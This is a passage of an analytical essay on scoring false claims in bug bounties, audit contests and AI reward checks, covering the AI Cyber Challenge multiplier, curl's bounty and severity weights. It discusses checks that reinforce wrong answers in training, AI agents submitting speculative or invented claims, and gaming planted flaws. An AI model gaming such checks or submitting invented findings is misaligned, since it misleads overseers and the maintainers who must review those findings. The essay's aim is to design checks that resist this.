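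Majority votes improve accuracy less than expected because the judges make the same mistakes. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the majority is right only about 82% of the time, according to a formula in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026).

The factor 1 − α − β in the threshold formula, which statisticians call Youden's index, J, also matters when a check supplies the reward for training an AI model. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed training in which a model writes several answers to a problem and the training method reinforces those that score above the group's average. Wrong answers should gradually die out if J is positive, with errors in the check only slowing this down, but they take over if J is negative. The team trained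 a small model on Python problems with artificial errors in the rewards and found that training switched from improving the model to making it worse at about J = 0.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined the errors that occur naturally when software tests are incomplete. As the theory predicts, wrongly accepted answers didn't become more common in any of the three model families. In two of the three, they didn't become rarer either, even when training ran twice as long.

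A positive J isn't enough to deter false claims when finders can choose whether to submit. The judges in *Beyond Consensus* have a J of roughly 0.2, so in the model of Rad and colleagues they could still teach a system to prefer right answers. But that model requires an answer to every problem and compares the answers with each other, whereas a finder can stay silent and score zero. The organiser therefore needs false claims to lose points on average, which with these judges requires C to be above 3.

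### Checking only a sample

Organisers can save money by checking only a random share s of the claims after submission. If unchecked claims score nothing, a finder's expected score is s times what it would be if every claim were checked, so the reporting threshold stays the same but the reward for effort falls. If the organiser checks one claim in five, a finding that took a week to make is worth a fifth as much on average, and some finders will stop looking. Multiplying both R and C by five restores the average, but individual scores then depend much more on luck.

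Accepting unchecked claims by default is far riskier. A false claim now fails only if the organiser checks it and the check works, which has probability s(1 − α). To deter invented claims, C must exceed

R × [1 − s(1 − α)] / [s(1 − α)].

With α = 0.3 and one claim in five checked, the minimum penalty rises from 0.43 to about 6.1.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, studied sampling for a related problem, in which students mark each other's essays. If a teaching assistant also marks the essay, the student's reward depends on how well the two marks agree; otherwise the reward is fixed. The main alternative, peer prediction, rewards students for agreeing with each other. Gao and colleagues point out that students can agree without reading carefully, for example by all marking according to length or grammar. They prove that the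 simple sampling scheme gives stronger incentives for honest work, with fewer trusted marks, than the peer-prediction schemes they examined. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) is more favourable to peer prediction where experts are expensive, and offers a measure of how much checking peer prediction can replace.

The fixed reward works because each student has to mark particular essays. But auditors decide how many claims to make, and a fixed reward for every unchecked claim would encourage them to submit thousands, so unchecked claims in audits should earn nothing. Even then, sampling suits training or ranking better than a live audit, where the client wants to know about every flaw, including those in unchecked reports.

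### Refute-or-Promote

An organiser can ask challengers to refute a claim and accept it if they fail, rather than checking it directly. Agarwal tried this with AI agents in a 31-day search for defects in cryptographic libraries, compilers, the C++ standard and other targets.

In the final version of the method, several agents first look for flaws in different parts of the target. For each candidate, one agent argues that the flaw is real and two try to refute it. The challengers see only the claim, so the advocate's reasoning can't influence them. Surviving candidates go to a larger group of two advocates and three challengers, one of them a more capable model. The method then requires an actual test where one is possible. Finally, because models from the same family may share blind spots, a model from a different company reviews the claim with very little background.

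The agents rejected about 79% of roughly 171 candidates. The first round eliminated around 63%, and the second around 42% of those remaining. The outside model rejected only about five candidates, but these had survived everything else. On the two targets where Agarwal applied the finished method, the agents rejected 25 of 30 candidates. The campaign led to four entries in the public register of software vulnerabilities, one still under embargo, and an accepted correction to the C++ standard. The campaign cost about $250, not counting Agarwal's time.

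The study's best-known failure happened before testing was required. The agents claimed that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had a padding oracle. This is a flaw that lets an attacker send altered encrypted messages and tell from the program's responses whether each one decrypted to correctly formatted data. With enough attempts, the attacker can work out a secret message. The claim was wrong because the agents assumed that correct formatting meant the program had recovered the real key. An altered message with correct formatting produces a wrong key, which fails the next step just as badly formatted data would. The program responds identically in both cases, so the attacker learns nothing.

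Ten dedicated reviewers all endorsed the claim. In his section on OpenSSL, Agarwal describes ten reviewers in a campaign of more than 80 agents, but in his conclusion he writes that all 80 or more endorsed it. Either way, adversarial reviewers were among those who failed to reject it. A fresh agent then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases, which refuted the claim.

Challengers can also unanimously reject a real flaw. In one case they rejected an overflow in lcms2, a colour-management library, because triggering it seemed to need a file of at least 174 megabytes, which no attacker could plausibly deliver. A person overruled them, and another agent found a 4.8-kilobyte file that triggered the overflow. The flaw is now one of the four in the public register.

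We can't calculate α or β from this campaign because nobody knows how many of the rejected candidates were real, and Agarwal changed the method during it. He was also the only operator and ran no comparison with parts of the method removed. The 79% figure is the share of candidates the challengers rejected, so a group that rejected everything would score 100%. But the OpenSSL case is good evidence that surviving many similar challengers does not replace a test. If verification relies on challengers, giving them different information and different underlying models helps.

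### Planting flaws

Besides measuring recall, seeded flaws can help estimate how many real flaws the code contains. If a finder reports seven of ten seeded flaws and 14 real ones, the code probably contained about 20 real flaws, provided the real ones were as easy to find as the seeded ones.

In the AI Cyber Challenge final, the 48 scored projects contained 63 known flaws. Experts had made most of them by hand, modelling them on old flaws, so that AI systems couldn't recall them from training. The organisers also sent the teams 13 security alerts, five of them false, to see whether the systems could tell the difference.

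Planted flaws can also encourage people to search. A bug bounty may pay nothing if the software turns out to be sound, which discourages people from starting. Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024), in *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, propose planting a bug and paying a prize for finding it. In their model, each person has a private cost of searching and takes part if the expected prizes cover it. One planted bug is enough, because several would attract no more searchers than the easiest of them would alone. Planting helps most when real bugs are valuable or likely to exist, or when the budget is small.

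In one example, there are two potential searchers, whose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. There is a 50% chance that a real bug exists, and each searcher has a 50% chance of finding it if it does. The organiser values the bug at 2. With a prize budget of 0.5 and no planted bug, each person has about a 12% chance of searching. Moving some of the budget to an easy planted bug raises this to 22%, and the organiser's expected benefit after prizes rises from 0.088 to 0.111. With a budget above about 0.94, the planted bug gives no advantage.

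Planted and real bugs may carry different prizes, so finders might suspect the organiser of calling a real bug planted to pay less. Gersbach and colleagues suggest publishing a cryptographic commitment before the search, which is a record that the organiser can't alter and that reveals nothing until the organiser opens it. They also suggest first reading the reports from people who found the planted bug. This could save a lot of time, because in a study they cite, fewer than a quarter of submissions on major bounty platforms were valid.

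The model assumes that anyone who searches has a fixed chance of finding each bug, so it leaves out the most obvious way to cheat, which is to look only for planted flaws. A participant might recognise these by an unusual coding style or a recent edit and ignore everything else. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (2022) found a similar problem without deliberate cheating. Detectors trained on artificial bugs could exceed 90% accuracy in tests, but fewer than 10% of their reports on real software were correct, which the paper attributes to the difference between artificial and real bugs. This evidence is older and concerns trained detectors, but a score based only on planted flaws would give people and AI agents a reason to specialise in the same way.

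The obvious remedy is to award points for unplanted flaws too. *PatchIsland* (2026), which describes a repair system for the AI Cyber Challenge, confirms that the contest did so. Eight of the final's projects contained no planted flaws, so a system that looked only for planted flaws would have scored nothing on those projects.

### Real flaws that nobody can confirm

A real flaw may still be unconfirmed when the organiser has to settle the scores. OpenAI admits in *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) that it cannot reliably tell whether an agent that reports a flaw missing from the reference list is mistaken or has found something human auditors overlooked. The benchmark gives no credit for such reports, so an agent has no reason to look for flaws that earlier auditors missed, although a client would probably value those most.

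The AI Cyber Challenge could reward participants for finding unlisted flaws because an input that triggers a flaw shows that the flaw is real, whether or not anyone planted it. But this check requires software that feeds inputs into the program. Five further projects lacked that software, and the organisers left them out of the scoring.

Treating unconfirmed claims as false increases β. Suppose R and C are both 1 and the check can confirm only half of the real flaws of some difficult kind. A finder who is certain she has found one can expect 0.5 − 0.5, or zero, so she has no reason to report it. If unconfirmed claims score zero instead, she can expect half a point. But finders can then avoid the penalty by making doubtful claims hard to test, and those claims still use up the judge's time.

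An organiser could also keep the claim open and pay later if the developers fix the flaw or somebody exploits it. Some of Agarwal's findings were still under review or embargo when he published, and the status of two fixes was disputed. A contest could hold back part of its prize money for such cases. AI training usually needs a reward straight away, so a late confirmation would help only if the AI's developers kept the original claim and used it in a later round of training.

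## How much should a false claim cost?

curl is a program for transferring data over the internet, and Stenberg, its founder, puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion. In April 2019 the project began paying for reports of security flaws, while wrong reports cost their senders no money. It stopped paying on 31 January 2026, which Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, called an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". The project's new policy, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, says that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

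The project also moved its reports from HackerOne, which had hosted the bounty, to GitHub. That turned out to be a mistake, and in *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) announced a return to HackerOne from 1 March, still without rewards. In his weekly update of 12 February, Stenberg (2026) wrote that fewer reports were arriving, though some were still AI-generated junk. By his update of 11 April (Stenberg, 2026), reports were arriving at a little over twice the 2025 rate, but they were much better. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) dates the change to the return to HackerOne in March. daily.dev's summary of that post puts the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities at about 15–16%.

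Nobody can say how much of this was due to ending the bounty, because the project also changed platform twice in the same few weeks and AI tools for finding flaws were improving quickly.

HackerOne also paused the Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid researchers more than $1.5 million since 2012. The case is often told alongside curl's, but HackerOne gave a different reason. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, the company said that AI-assisted research was expanding the discovery of flaws and pointed to the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them. The programme was still paused in May 2026. According to a report carried by Blizine that month, a spokesperson did not directly answer whether AI-generated reports had played a role. Penalizing false claims won't solve the problem if it comes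 from having too many valid findings to fix.

### The break-even probability

If there is no penalty for false claims, only the effort of writing a report discourages a finder from submitting a doubtful one. A 1% chance of a $1,000 bounty is worth $10 on average, which is enough to justify submitting a report that an AI system can write in a minute.

A penalty for false claims discourages finders from submitting claims that are unlikely to be true. If the check is perfect, a claim with probability p of being true earns pR − (1 − p)C on average, where R is the reward and C is the penalty. A finder therefore gains on average from submitting a claim only when p is above C/(R + C). An organiser who wants only claims with a probability above t can set C = tR/(1 − t). The penalty must be a ninth of the reward for a threshold of 10%, equal to the reward for 50%, and nine times the reward for 90%.

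In the earlier example of Ana and Ben, a real finding earned ten points and a false claim lost two, so a claim was worth making if its chance of being right was above 2/12, or about 17%. Ben was right 22.5% of the time, so his forty claims still earned him 28 points. He would probably have scored higher by leaving out the claims he thought least likely to be right.

A penalty can easily be too high. By the same formula, a finder who is right 15% of the time breaks even when the penalty is about 0.18 of the reward. If a bounty charged as much for a wrong report as it paid for a right one, reporters as accurate as curl's were in spring 2026 would lose money on average, even though Stenberg was pleased with the quality of their reports.

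### Four ways to charge for mistakes

A fixed deduction is the easiest to understand, and finders can work out the threshold before they submit anything. But it doesn't deter someone with nothing to lose. If scores can't fall below zero, a contestant with no verified findings can guess freely. If scores can go negative, a contestant with a bad score may be able to open a new account.

A deposit avoids this problem because the finder pays before anyone checks the claim. If she gets a deposit D back when the claim succeeds, her threshold is D/(R + D), the same as for a deduction of that size. Immunefi charges a fee for every report. If a platform keeps a fee F whether or not the claim succeeds, the threshold is F/R. With a reward of 10, a refundable deposit of 2 gives a threshold of 17% and a non-refundable fee of 2 gives 20%. The fee also helps pay for checking, but honest finders pay it even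 on their best reports. Either charge keeps out people who can't afford it.

A platform can instead exclude participants whose claims are wrong too often. CodeHawks, which runs audit contests, sets the limit at 85% invalid findings. Suppose a contestant loses all her earnings if more than 85% of her findings are invalid, and she has three valid ones worth ten points each. She can add 17 false claims without losing any points. After that, one more false claim would lose her 30 points while a true one would earn 10, so the confidence she needs to submit a claim jumps from 0 to 75%. A cutoff like this stops people from submitting hundreds of guesses, but it does little about moderate carelessness and wouldn't affect Ben, whose claims were 77.5% invalid. It might also exclude an honest participant working where few reports are confirmed, since curl's confirmation rate in spring 2026 was about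 the 15% needed to stay within the limit.

The remaining option is an accuracy multiplier, which scales a participant's whole score by the share of its submissions that were correct. A mistake then takes more points from a participant with a high score. DARPA used a multiplier in the 2025 final of its AI Cyber Challenge, which is the best case for studying the effects of such a penalty because the rules and results are public.

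### The scoring rules of the AI Cyber Challenge

Each of the seven finalists built a system that had to find and repair flaws without human help. The organisers sent these systems a series of software projects, called challenges, and added up the scores from all of them. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) sets out the formula for a single challenge:

score = M × (proofs + patches + alert verdicts + bundles).

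A proof is an input that crashes the program, a patch is a code change that removes a flaw, and an alert verdict is a judgment on whether one of the organisers' security alerts is correct. M is the accuracy multiplier.

| Submission | Points at the start | Accurate | Inaccurate | No effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | 2 | Crashes the program reliably, one per flaw | Crash can't be reproduced | A working duplicate |
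| Patch | 6 | Chosen for scoring | Doesn't apply or build, fixes no known flaw, or is redundant | Builds but fails the program's functional tests |
| Alert verdict | 1 | Final verdict, if right | Wrong, or later replaced | None |
| Bundle | Up to 7 | All links correct | Any link wrong, or a duplicate | None |

The points for proofs, patches and verdicts fell steadily to half their starting value at the deadline, so a patch was worth 6 points at the start and 3 by the end.

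Under the accuracy rules, a patch that broke the program's normal functions didn't count as a mistake, but a working patch for a flaw the team had already fixed did. DARPA excused the broken patches on the grounds that developers often revise a patch after automatic tests reject it, and that a system might not be able to run those tests itself. Redundant patches only made more work for reviewers, whereas duplicate proofs were useful because the organisers tested every patch against all the proofs of the same flaw, including those from rival teams.

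A bundle stated which proof, patch and alert concerned the same flaw. Correctly linking a proof with its patch earned half their combined value, up to 4 points, and adding the right alert earned 3 more. If any link was wrong, the bundle's value became negative. Under the guide, the alert bonus then fell to zero, so a bundle could lose at most 4 points, although Zhang and colleagues give the range as −7 to 7.

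Bundles therefore carried a much larger penalty than the rest of the contest. A bundle that correctly linked a proof and a patch scored 4 points. Adding an alert raised the score to 7 if the alert belonged there and lowered it to −4 if it didn't, so a team stood to gain 3 points or lose 8. Ignoring the multiplier, the team should have added the alert only if it was at least 8/11, or 73%, sure.

### What one more claim puts at risk

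Let r be the number of accurate submissions divided by the number of accurate and inaccurate ones. The multiplier is

M = 1 − (1 − r)⁴.

At 90% accuracy M is 0.9999, so the team loses almost nothing. At 50% it is 0.9375, and at 20% it is 0.5904. Zhang and colleagues explain that the organisers chose the fourth power to punish very low accuracy while leaving teams room to experiment. DARPA also wanted to discourage teams from submitting guess after guess to the checking system to learn which ones are right.

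A team with nine correct proofs in a challenge, each worth two points, and one inaccurate submission scores 18 × 0.9999, or 17.998. If it submits another proof and the proof is correct, its score rises to 19.999. If the proof is wrong, the team's accuracy falls to 9/11 and its score to 17.980. The team could therefore gain 2.000 points or lose 0.018, so the break-even probability is 0.018/2.018, or about 0.9%. The next table repeats the calculation for other records, again with two points for each correct proof.

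| Right and wrong so far | M | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 1.0000 | 2.00 | 0.001 | 0.07% |
| 9 and 1 | 0.9999 | 2.00 | 0.018 | 0.9% |
| 7 and 3 | 0.9919 | 2.02 | 0.131 | 6% |
| 4 and 6 | 0.8704 | 2.15 | 0.275 | 11% |
| 1 and 9 | 0.3439 | 1.52 | 0.054 | 3% |

A team with a good record therefore risked almost nothing by guessing. This makes some sense, since a maintainer will put up with a wild guess from somebody who is usually right. But even a team with four right claims and six wrong ones gained on average from any claim with more than an 11% chance of success. The threshold was even lower for a patch, because a patch earned three times as much as a proof.

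The bottom row is harder to defend. The threshold falls again for a very inaccurate team because another mistake can barely lower its score. A team with no correct submissions in a challenge has a score of zero and can't lose points by guessing, although its mistakes will reduce the value of whatever it finds later. The multiplier also reset with each challenge, so a team that submitted many bad patches on one project was penalized for them only on that project.

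The scoring mainly deterred large numbers of false claims. For the team with nine correct claims and one false one, the next false claim subtracts 0.018 points, but the tenth in a row subtracts 0.27, about fifteen times as much. Thirty false claims in a row would take away more than a third of its score for the challenge. A system that evaluated each guess separately, using its accuracy at the start, would badly underestimate the total penalty for making all of them.

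### How the penalties changed the ranking

Before penalties, the security company Theori was ahead of Trail of Bits, another security company, by 227.0 points to 220.0, but penalties put it behind by 210.7 to 219.4 and moved it from second place to third. The figures below come from the results that Zhang and colleagues published. The scores before penalties are the published scores with the penalties added back. The figures for proofs and patches include only those that counted for or against a team's accuracy.

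| Team | Proofs, share accurate | Patches, share accurate | Before penalties | Penalty | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43, 100% | 37, 84% | 393.2 | 0.4 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 31, 90% | 24, 79% | 220.0 | 0.6 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 55, 62% | 63, 32% | 227.0 | 16.3 | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 35, 80% | 60, 23% | 167.2 | 13.5 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 31, 90% | 11, 100% | 136.0 | 0.1 | 135.9 |
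| 42-b3yond-6ug | 45, 91% | 4, 75% | 105.3 | 0.3 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1, 100% | 3, 33% | 10.7 | 1.1 | 9.6 |

Five of the seven teams lost about a point or less. Judging by the accuracy rates, Theori made about 69 inaccurate submissions and lost roughly a quarter of a point for each, while Trail of Bits made about eight and lost less than a tenth of a point for each. A flat deduction of 0.12 points for every inaccurate submission would also have put Trail of Bits ahead, so the change of places didn't depend much on the exact formula.

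Theori's result doesn't prove that speculation was a bad strategy. Twenty of its patches scored, and nobody has published how many of those began as guesses. Three more patches submitted fairly early would have earned about 17 points, slightly more than the whole penalty. Zhang and colleagues found that the invalid patches from Theori and Fuzzing Brain came in bursts on one or two challenges. They suspect the systems generated patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates, so some of the penalty may have been for submitting duplicates rather than for speculating.

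The ranking is also a poor guide to what the teams could do, because several systems broke down. The final had seven phases, but Trail of Bits showed no activity after the third, and Theori showed none after the fourth. Team Atlanta led by more than 170 points, so it would have won under almost any penalty.

Of the 99 bundles, 91 were right, compared with about half of the 202 patches that counted towards accuracy. The stiffer penalty may have made teams more careful, but most bundles linked a proof to the patch a system had made from it, which is hard to get wrong. Seven of the eight failures happened because the patch didn't work.

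### How teams held back risky patches

The riskiest submissions were patches for suspected flaws that a team had no proof of. Without a crashing input, the system can't test whether its patch fixes anything. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals*, written before the results were known, gives a best guess about each team's policy based on interviews with the finalists. It reports that Trail of Bits, Shellphish and Team Atlanta never submitted patches without proofs, and that Team Atlanta had disabled its ability to make them to avoid penalties. Theori's mathematical model allowed up to two speculative patches for every one backed by a proof.

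The systems that did submit speculative patches also waited before doing so. Zhang and colleagues found that Theori's system held these patches back for at least 45 minutes and took into account how well its proven patches had done. Fuzzing Brain waited until half the time had passed, and Lacrosse until 30 minutes before the deadline. During the wait, a system might find a proof and be able to test its patch. In a twelve-hour challenge, waiting 45 minutes reduced a patch's maximum score from 6 points to 5.8, while Fuzzing Brain's rule reduced it to 4.5 and Lacrosse's to 3.1. The time penalty therefore often lowered the score much more than the small loss of accuracy these teams were trying to avoid, at least for an occasional guess.

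Four teams also tried to avoid penalties for redundant patches by looking for the smallest set that stopped all the crashes they had found. In *Two-year Recap*, lkmidas describes how 42-b3yond-6ug's system did this. It tested the patch for each bug against the crashing inputs for the others. If two patches each stopped the other's crash, the system usually treated them as duplicates and submitted only one.

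The team added this machinery after the organisers announced their final rules on duplicates, very close to the deadline, and lkmidas calls testing it a nightmare. 42-b3yond-6ug earned the second-highest score for proofs but had only four patches counted, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a bug in its system for submitting patches. Nobody has shown that the late additions caused the bug, but complicated penalties make participants build more parts that can break. A late rule that affects every submission is especially risky in a contest where nobody can repair a system once it is running.

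### Setting the price

A reasonable starting point is to set the penalty at what a false claim costs the organiser. If rejecting one takes an engineer an hour, worth $100, and a real flaw earns the finder $5,000, then a $100 penalty makes a claim worth submitting when its chance of being right is above 100/5,100, or about 2%. So when flaws are valuable and checking is quick, the organiser should be willing to read claims that are almost certainly wrong. A false claim does much more harm when reviewers have a backlog, because it then delays a real one.

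The penalty also affects how much finders check their own work. Suppose a finder can run a test that costs her v and shows whether her claim is true. Submitting without the test earns pR − (1 − p)C on average. Running the test and submitting only if the claim is true earns pR − v. Testing is therefore the better choice when

v < (1 − p)C.

If false claims carry no penalty, a finder does best to submit every doubtful claim untested and leave the testing to the organiser. Suppose the reward for a true claim is 10, the effort of testing is worth 1, and the claim has a 40% chance of being true. She will then test it first once the penalty exceeds about 1.7. If the penalty equals the value of the organiser's work in rejecting a false claim, she will test whenever that takes less work than she can expect to save the organiser.

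In *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016) argue that bounties attract so many invalid reports partly because finders and organisations have different interests. They use an economic model to compare existing ways of getting finders to validate more carefully, and they propose an approach that would let each finder validate as much as suits their own circumstances. This is a good argument against relying on a single accuracy cutoff, which holds all finders to the same standard even though one may be able to test a claim in a minute while another needs a week. A penalty for each false claim lets the first finder test everything and the second occasionally submit an untested claim, accepting the penalty if it is false.

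This reasoning applies to people and programs that respond to expected gains. It doesn't help much with someone who wrongly believes an AI-written report is sound. If they think its claim is 95% likely to be true, a moderate penalty won't stop them from submitting the first report, although losing a few deposits may make them less confident about later ones.

### Do penalties silence good reports?

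The main objection to penalties is that they discourage uncertain reports, which can be the most valuable. A finder who is 30% sure she has found a way to empty a smart contract won't report it if the penalty equals the reward, even though the client would happily spend an hour checking. Agarwal's challengers unanimously rejected the overflow in lcms2 before another agent showed that it was real. A finder who shared their doubts might not have reported it if the penalty for a false claim had been heavy.

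A claim can also be wrong and still be useful. Stenberg reported that curl received seven security reports in one week of April 2026 and that the team confirmed one. He noted that reporters still tended to send in what the team concluded were "just bugs" and, in several recent cases, unclear documentation. A strict scheme would count these as false claims because they aren't security flaws, but a maintainer may well want to fix them.

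The objection is weaker where finders can test their claims. Consider the finder with a 40% chance of being right, a reward of 10 and a test that costs 1. With a penalty of 20, she would need to be 67% sure to submit without testing. But she can still run the test, submit only if it confirms the claim, and gain 3 on average. She would stay silent only if the test cost more than 4. Heavy penalties therefore do the most harm where finders can't test a claim or can't afford to, for instance because they can't run the client's software.

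An organiser can also limit the harm by deciding carefully what counts as false. DARPA's scheme had outcomes that neither helped nor hurt a team's accuracy, and curl's ordinary bugs would fit well in such a category. Penalties can depend on the claimed severity, and finders can state how likely they think a claim is to be true.

Newcomers are a harder problem because they have no record to offset a mistake, know less about how often they are right, and may not be able to afford a deposit. A rule based on past accuracy can keep them out altogether, even if their first report would have been excellent. An announcement beside Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* introduces such a rule. People who report vulnerabilities to the project now need a certain Signal, a score HackerOne bases on the results of their earlier reports.

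Platforms have reasons to be strict. GitHub's *Raising the bar* describes a sharp increase in reports that show no real security impact, including some with no demonstration and others whose attacks don't hold up under scrutiny. But Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, warned against dismissing AI-generated reports outright, because the company had recently been seeing better ones. Penalizing false claims fits this advice better than banning AI tools, since the penalty depends only on whether the report is right.

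As a compromise, the platform could let each new finder make a few mistakes without penalty, or accept a working demonstration in place of a track record. If it allows mistakes, it would have to verify who people are, because otherwise they could open new accounts to get the allowance again. A demonstration is harder to fake and costs the newcomer no money, but it again favours flaws that are easy to trigger. The AI Cyber Challenge can't settle which approach works better, because its finalists had already come through a semifinal of 42 teams and had three unscored rounds to learn from their mistakes.

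## How should severity count?

The right penalty for a false claim depends on how many points a true one would have earned, and most schemes award more points for more serious flaws. The labels low, medium and high rank flaws without specifying whether a high-severity flaw is worth two medium ones or twenty, so a scoring rule has to give each label a severity weight, the number of points a verified finding with that label earns.

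In a contest with a fixed prize pool, points determine each finder's share, so weights of 20 for a high-severity flaw and 6 for a medium one pay everybody the same as weights of 10 and 3. Only the ratio matters, and it affects which flaws finders look for. Suppose a finder needs about 50 hours to find a high-severity flaw and 12 hours to find a medium one. With weights of 10 and 3, she earns 0.2 points an hour from high-severity flaws and 0.25 from medium ones, so she looks for medium ones. With weights of 5 and 1, she earns 0.1 and 0.083, so she looks for high-severity ones. She switches when the ratio passes 50/12, or about 4.2.

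### Weights in use

Code4rena's *Awarding* gives a high-severity finding a weight of 10 and a medium a weight of 3. Code4rena is closing, but Cantina, another audit-contest platform, still publishes the same weights in its *Prize-pot Distribution*. CodeHawks' *Payouts* lists 5 and 1 as the current weights. Nethermind's *Reward Distribution* lists 16 and 8 for AgentArena, where the contestants are AI agents.

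Bug bounties set prices instead of shares. On 27 July 2026, GitHub (2026) replaced its price ranges with a single price for each severity. It pays more to researchers it has invited to a private programme. The table also includes the Ethereum Foundation's contest.

| Scheme | Critical | High | Medium | Low | High ÷ medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code4rena | – | 10 | 3 | Separate capped pool | 3.3 |
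| Cantina | – | 10 | 3 | Separate pool in some contests | 3.3 |
| CodeHawks | – | 5 | 1 | Separate, smaller pool | 5 |
| AgentArena | – | 16 | 8 | – | 2 |
| Ethereum Foundation | 30 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| GitHub, public | $10,000 | $5,000 | $2,000 | $250 | 2.5 |
| GitHub, invited | $30,000 or more | $20,000 | $7,500 | $1,000 | 2.7 |

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge had no severity weights.

An example from CodeHawks shows how much the ratio of high to medium weights can change a payout. Three auditors share $30,000. Auditor C found three mediums, one of which neither rival found, but only one high, which both rivals also found. At 5 to 1, C gets $5,490. Under the same rule for shared findings, C would get about $6,500 at 10 to 3 and $8,100 at 2 to 1. If highs and mediums counted equally, C would tie for first place.

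An organiser can also use different ratios for different rewards. In GitHub's public programme, a critical finding pays forty times as much as a low one. But a researcher can qualify for the private programme with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low ones, so a critical finding counts only as much as seven low ones there. A researcher who wants an invitation may therefore do best by collecting minor flaws, even though GitHub presents the changes as rewarding quality over quantity.

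### Deriving a weight from expected harm

The payout rules of the four audit platforms don't explain where their ratios come from. One way to derive a weight is to make it proportional to the harm the client can expect if nobody reports the flaw:

expected harm = probability of exploitation × damage if exploited.

CodeHawks, which is run by Cyfrin, already grades flaws on something like these two factors. Cyfrin's *Findings Severity* combines impact with likelihood. Likelihood is high if an attacker can take funds with a direct function call, medium if the attack needs specific conditions, such as a token with unusual parameters, and low if it depends on a variable that is hard to change.

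A lending application might have three flaws. The first allows a double withdrawal. It has a 30% chance of being exploited and would cost $2 million, so the expected harm is $600,000. The second lets someone freeze withdrawals for a day. It has a 20% chance of being exploited and would cost $300,000, so the expected harm is $60,000. The third is a rounding error with a 50% chance of being exploited, but it would cost only $2,000, so the expected harm is $1,000. Weights proportional to expected harm would be 600, 60 and 1, which are far steeper than those of any scheme in the table.

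One good reason for flatter weights is that judges make mistakes. Suppose that a fifth of the flaws labelled high are really mediums, and a fifth of those labelled medium are really highs. With the figures above, the average expected harm is $492,000 for a flaw labelled high and $168,000 for one labelled medium. The ratio falls from 10 to about 2.9, close to the one Code4rena and Cantina use. That match may well be a coincidence, but an organiser with unreliable labels should not make the weights as steep as the underlying harms.

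A report prevents harm only if nobody else would have made it. If there is a 90% chance that somebody else would have reported the double withdrawal, but only a 20% chance for the freeze, then reporting the double withdrawal prevents $60,000 of expected harm and reporting the freeze prevents $48,000. Rules for dividing points among duplicate reports already make some of this adjustment, so an organiser who also builds it into the severity weights would count that part twice.

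### What steep weights do

Steep weights draw effort towards rare, serious flaws, which is what some organisers want. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) announces a shift in the Firefox bounty towards the most critical threats and the highest-impact work.

The drawback for finders is an irregular income. At GitHub's public prices, a 2% chance per week of finding a critical flaw is worth $200 a week on average, the same as an 80% chance of finding a low-severity one. But a researcher who hunts only for critical flaws has a 36% chance of earning nothing in fifty weeks. People who need a steady income will tend to hunt for low-severity flaws unless critical ones pay considerably more than is needed to make average earnings equal. A company that runs an AI agent on hundreds of projects at once can mostly ignore this irregularity.

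Small flaws may also go unreported. If a report takes four hours to write and the finder values her time at $100 an hour, a $250 bounty doesn't cover the work, even for a flaw she has already found. One unreported rounding error may not matter to the client, but an attacker can sometimes combine several minor flaws into a serious attack.

The loss is smaller when a finder isn't sure how serious the flaw is. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that a judge will grade a seemingly low-severity flaw as high, the report is worth an expected 0.9 × $250 + 0.1 × $5,000, or $725, and she should write it. CodeHawks advises finders who are unsure about severity to submit anyway and let the judges decide. Steep weights therefore mainly suppress reports of plainly minor flaws.

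### Flat and proportional penalties

The reporting threshold is the penalty divided by the sum of the reward and the penalty. Because the reward is proportional to a claim's weight, a flat penalty gives small claims a much higher threshold than large ones. If the organiser makes the penalty proportional to the weight too, the weight cancels out and every claim has the same threshold. A penalty with both a flat and a proportional part has an effect between these two.

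| Weight | Flat penalty of 2 | Penalty of 20% of the weight | Penalty of 1 plus 20% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 17% | 23% |
| 3 | 40% | 17% | 35% |
| 1 | 67% | 17% | 55% |

A flat penalty makes sense when every false claim takes the organiser about the same effort to check, for example an hour of an engineer's time. That hour is worth spending on a 20% chance of a theft but not on a 20% chance of a rounding error, and finders facing a flat penalty will make the same choice. But steep weights already discourage small findings, and a flat penalty discourages them further.

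A proportional penalty is better when false alarms about serious flaws are disruptive, such as when they wake people at night or stop a release. It also suits a contest where the organiser wants similar precision at every severity, perhaps because the results will serve as a benchmark.

Errors in checking are another reason to scale the penalty with a claim's weight. Suppose the judge accepts 30% of invented claims and each rejected claim loses a flat 2 points. An invented claim worth ten points then earns 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2, or 1.6 points on average, while one worth a single point loses 1.1. The flat penalty therefore deters invented claims except those worth the most points. A penalty of 45% of the claim's weight would deter them at every level.

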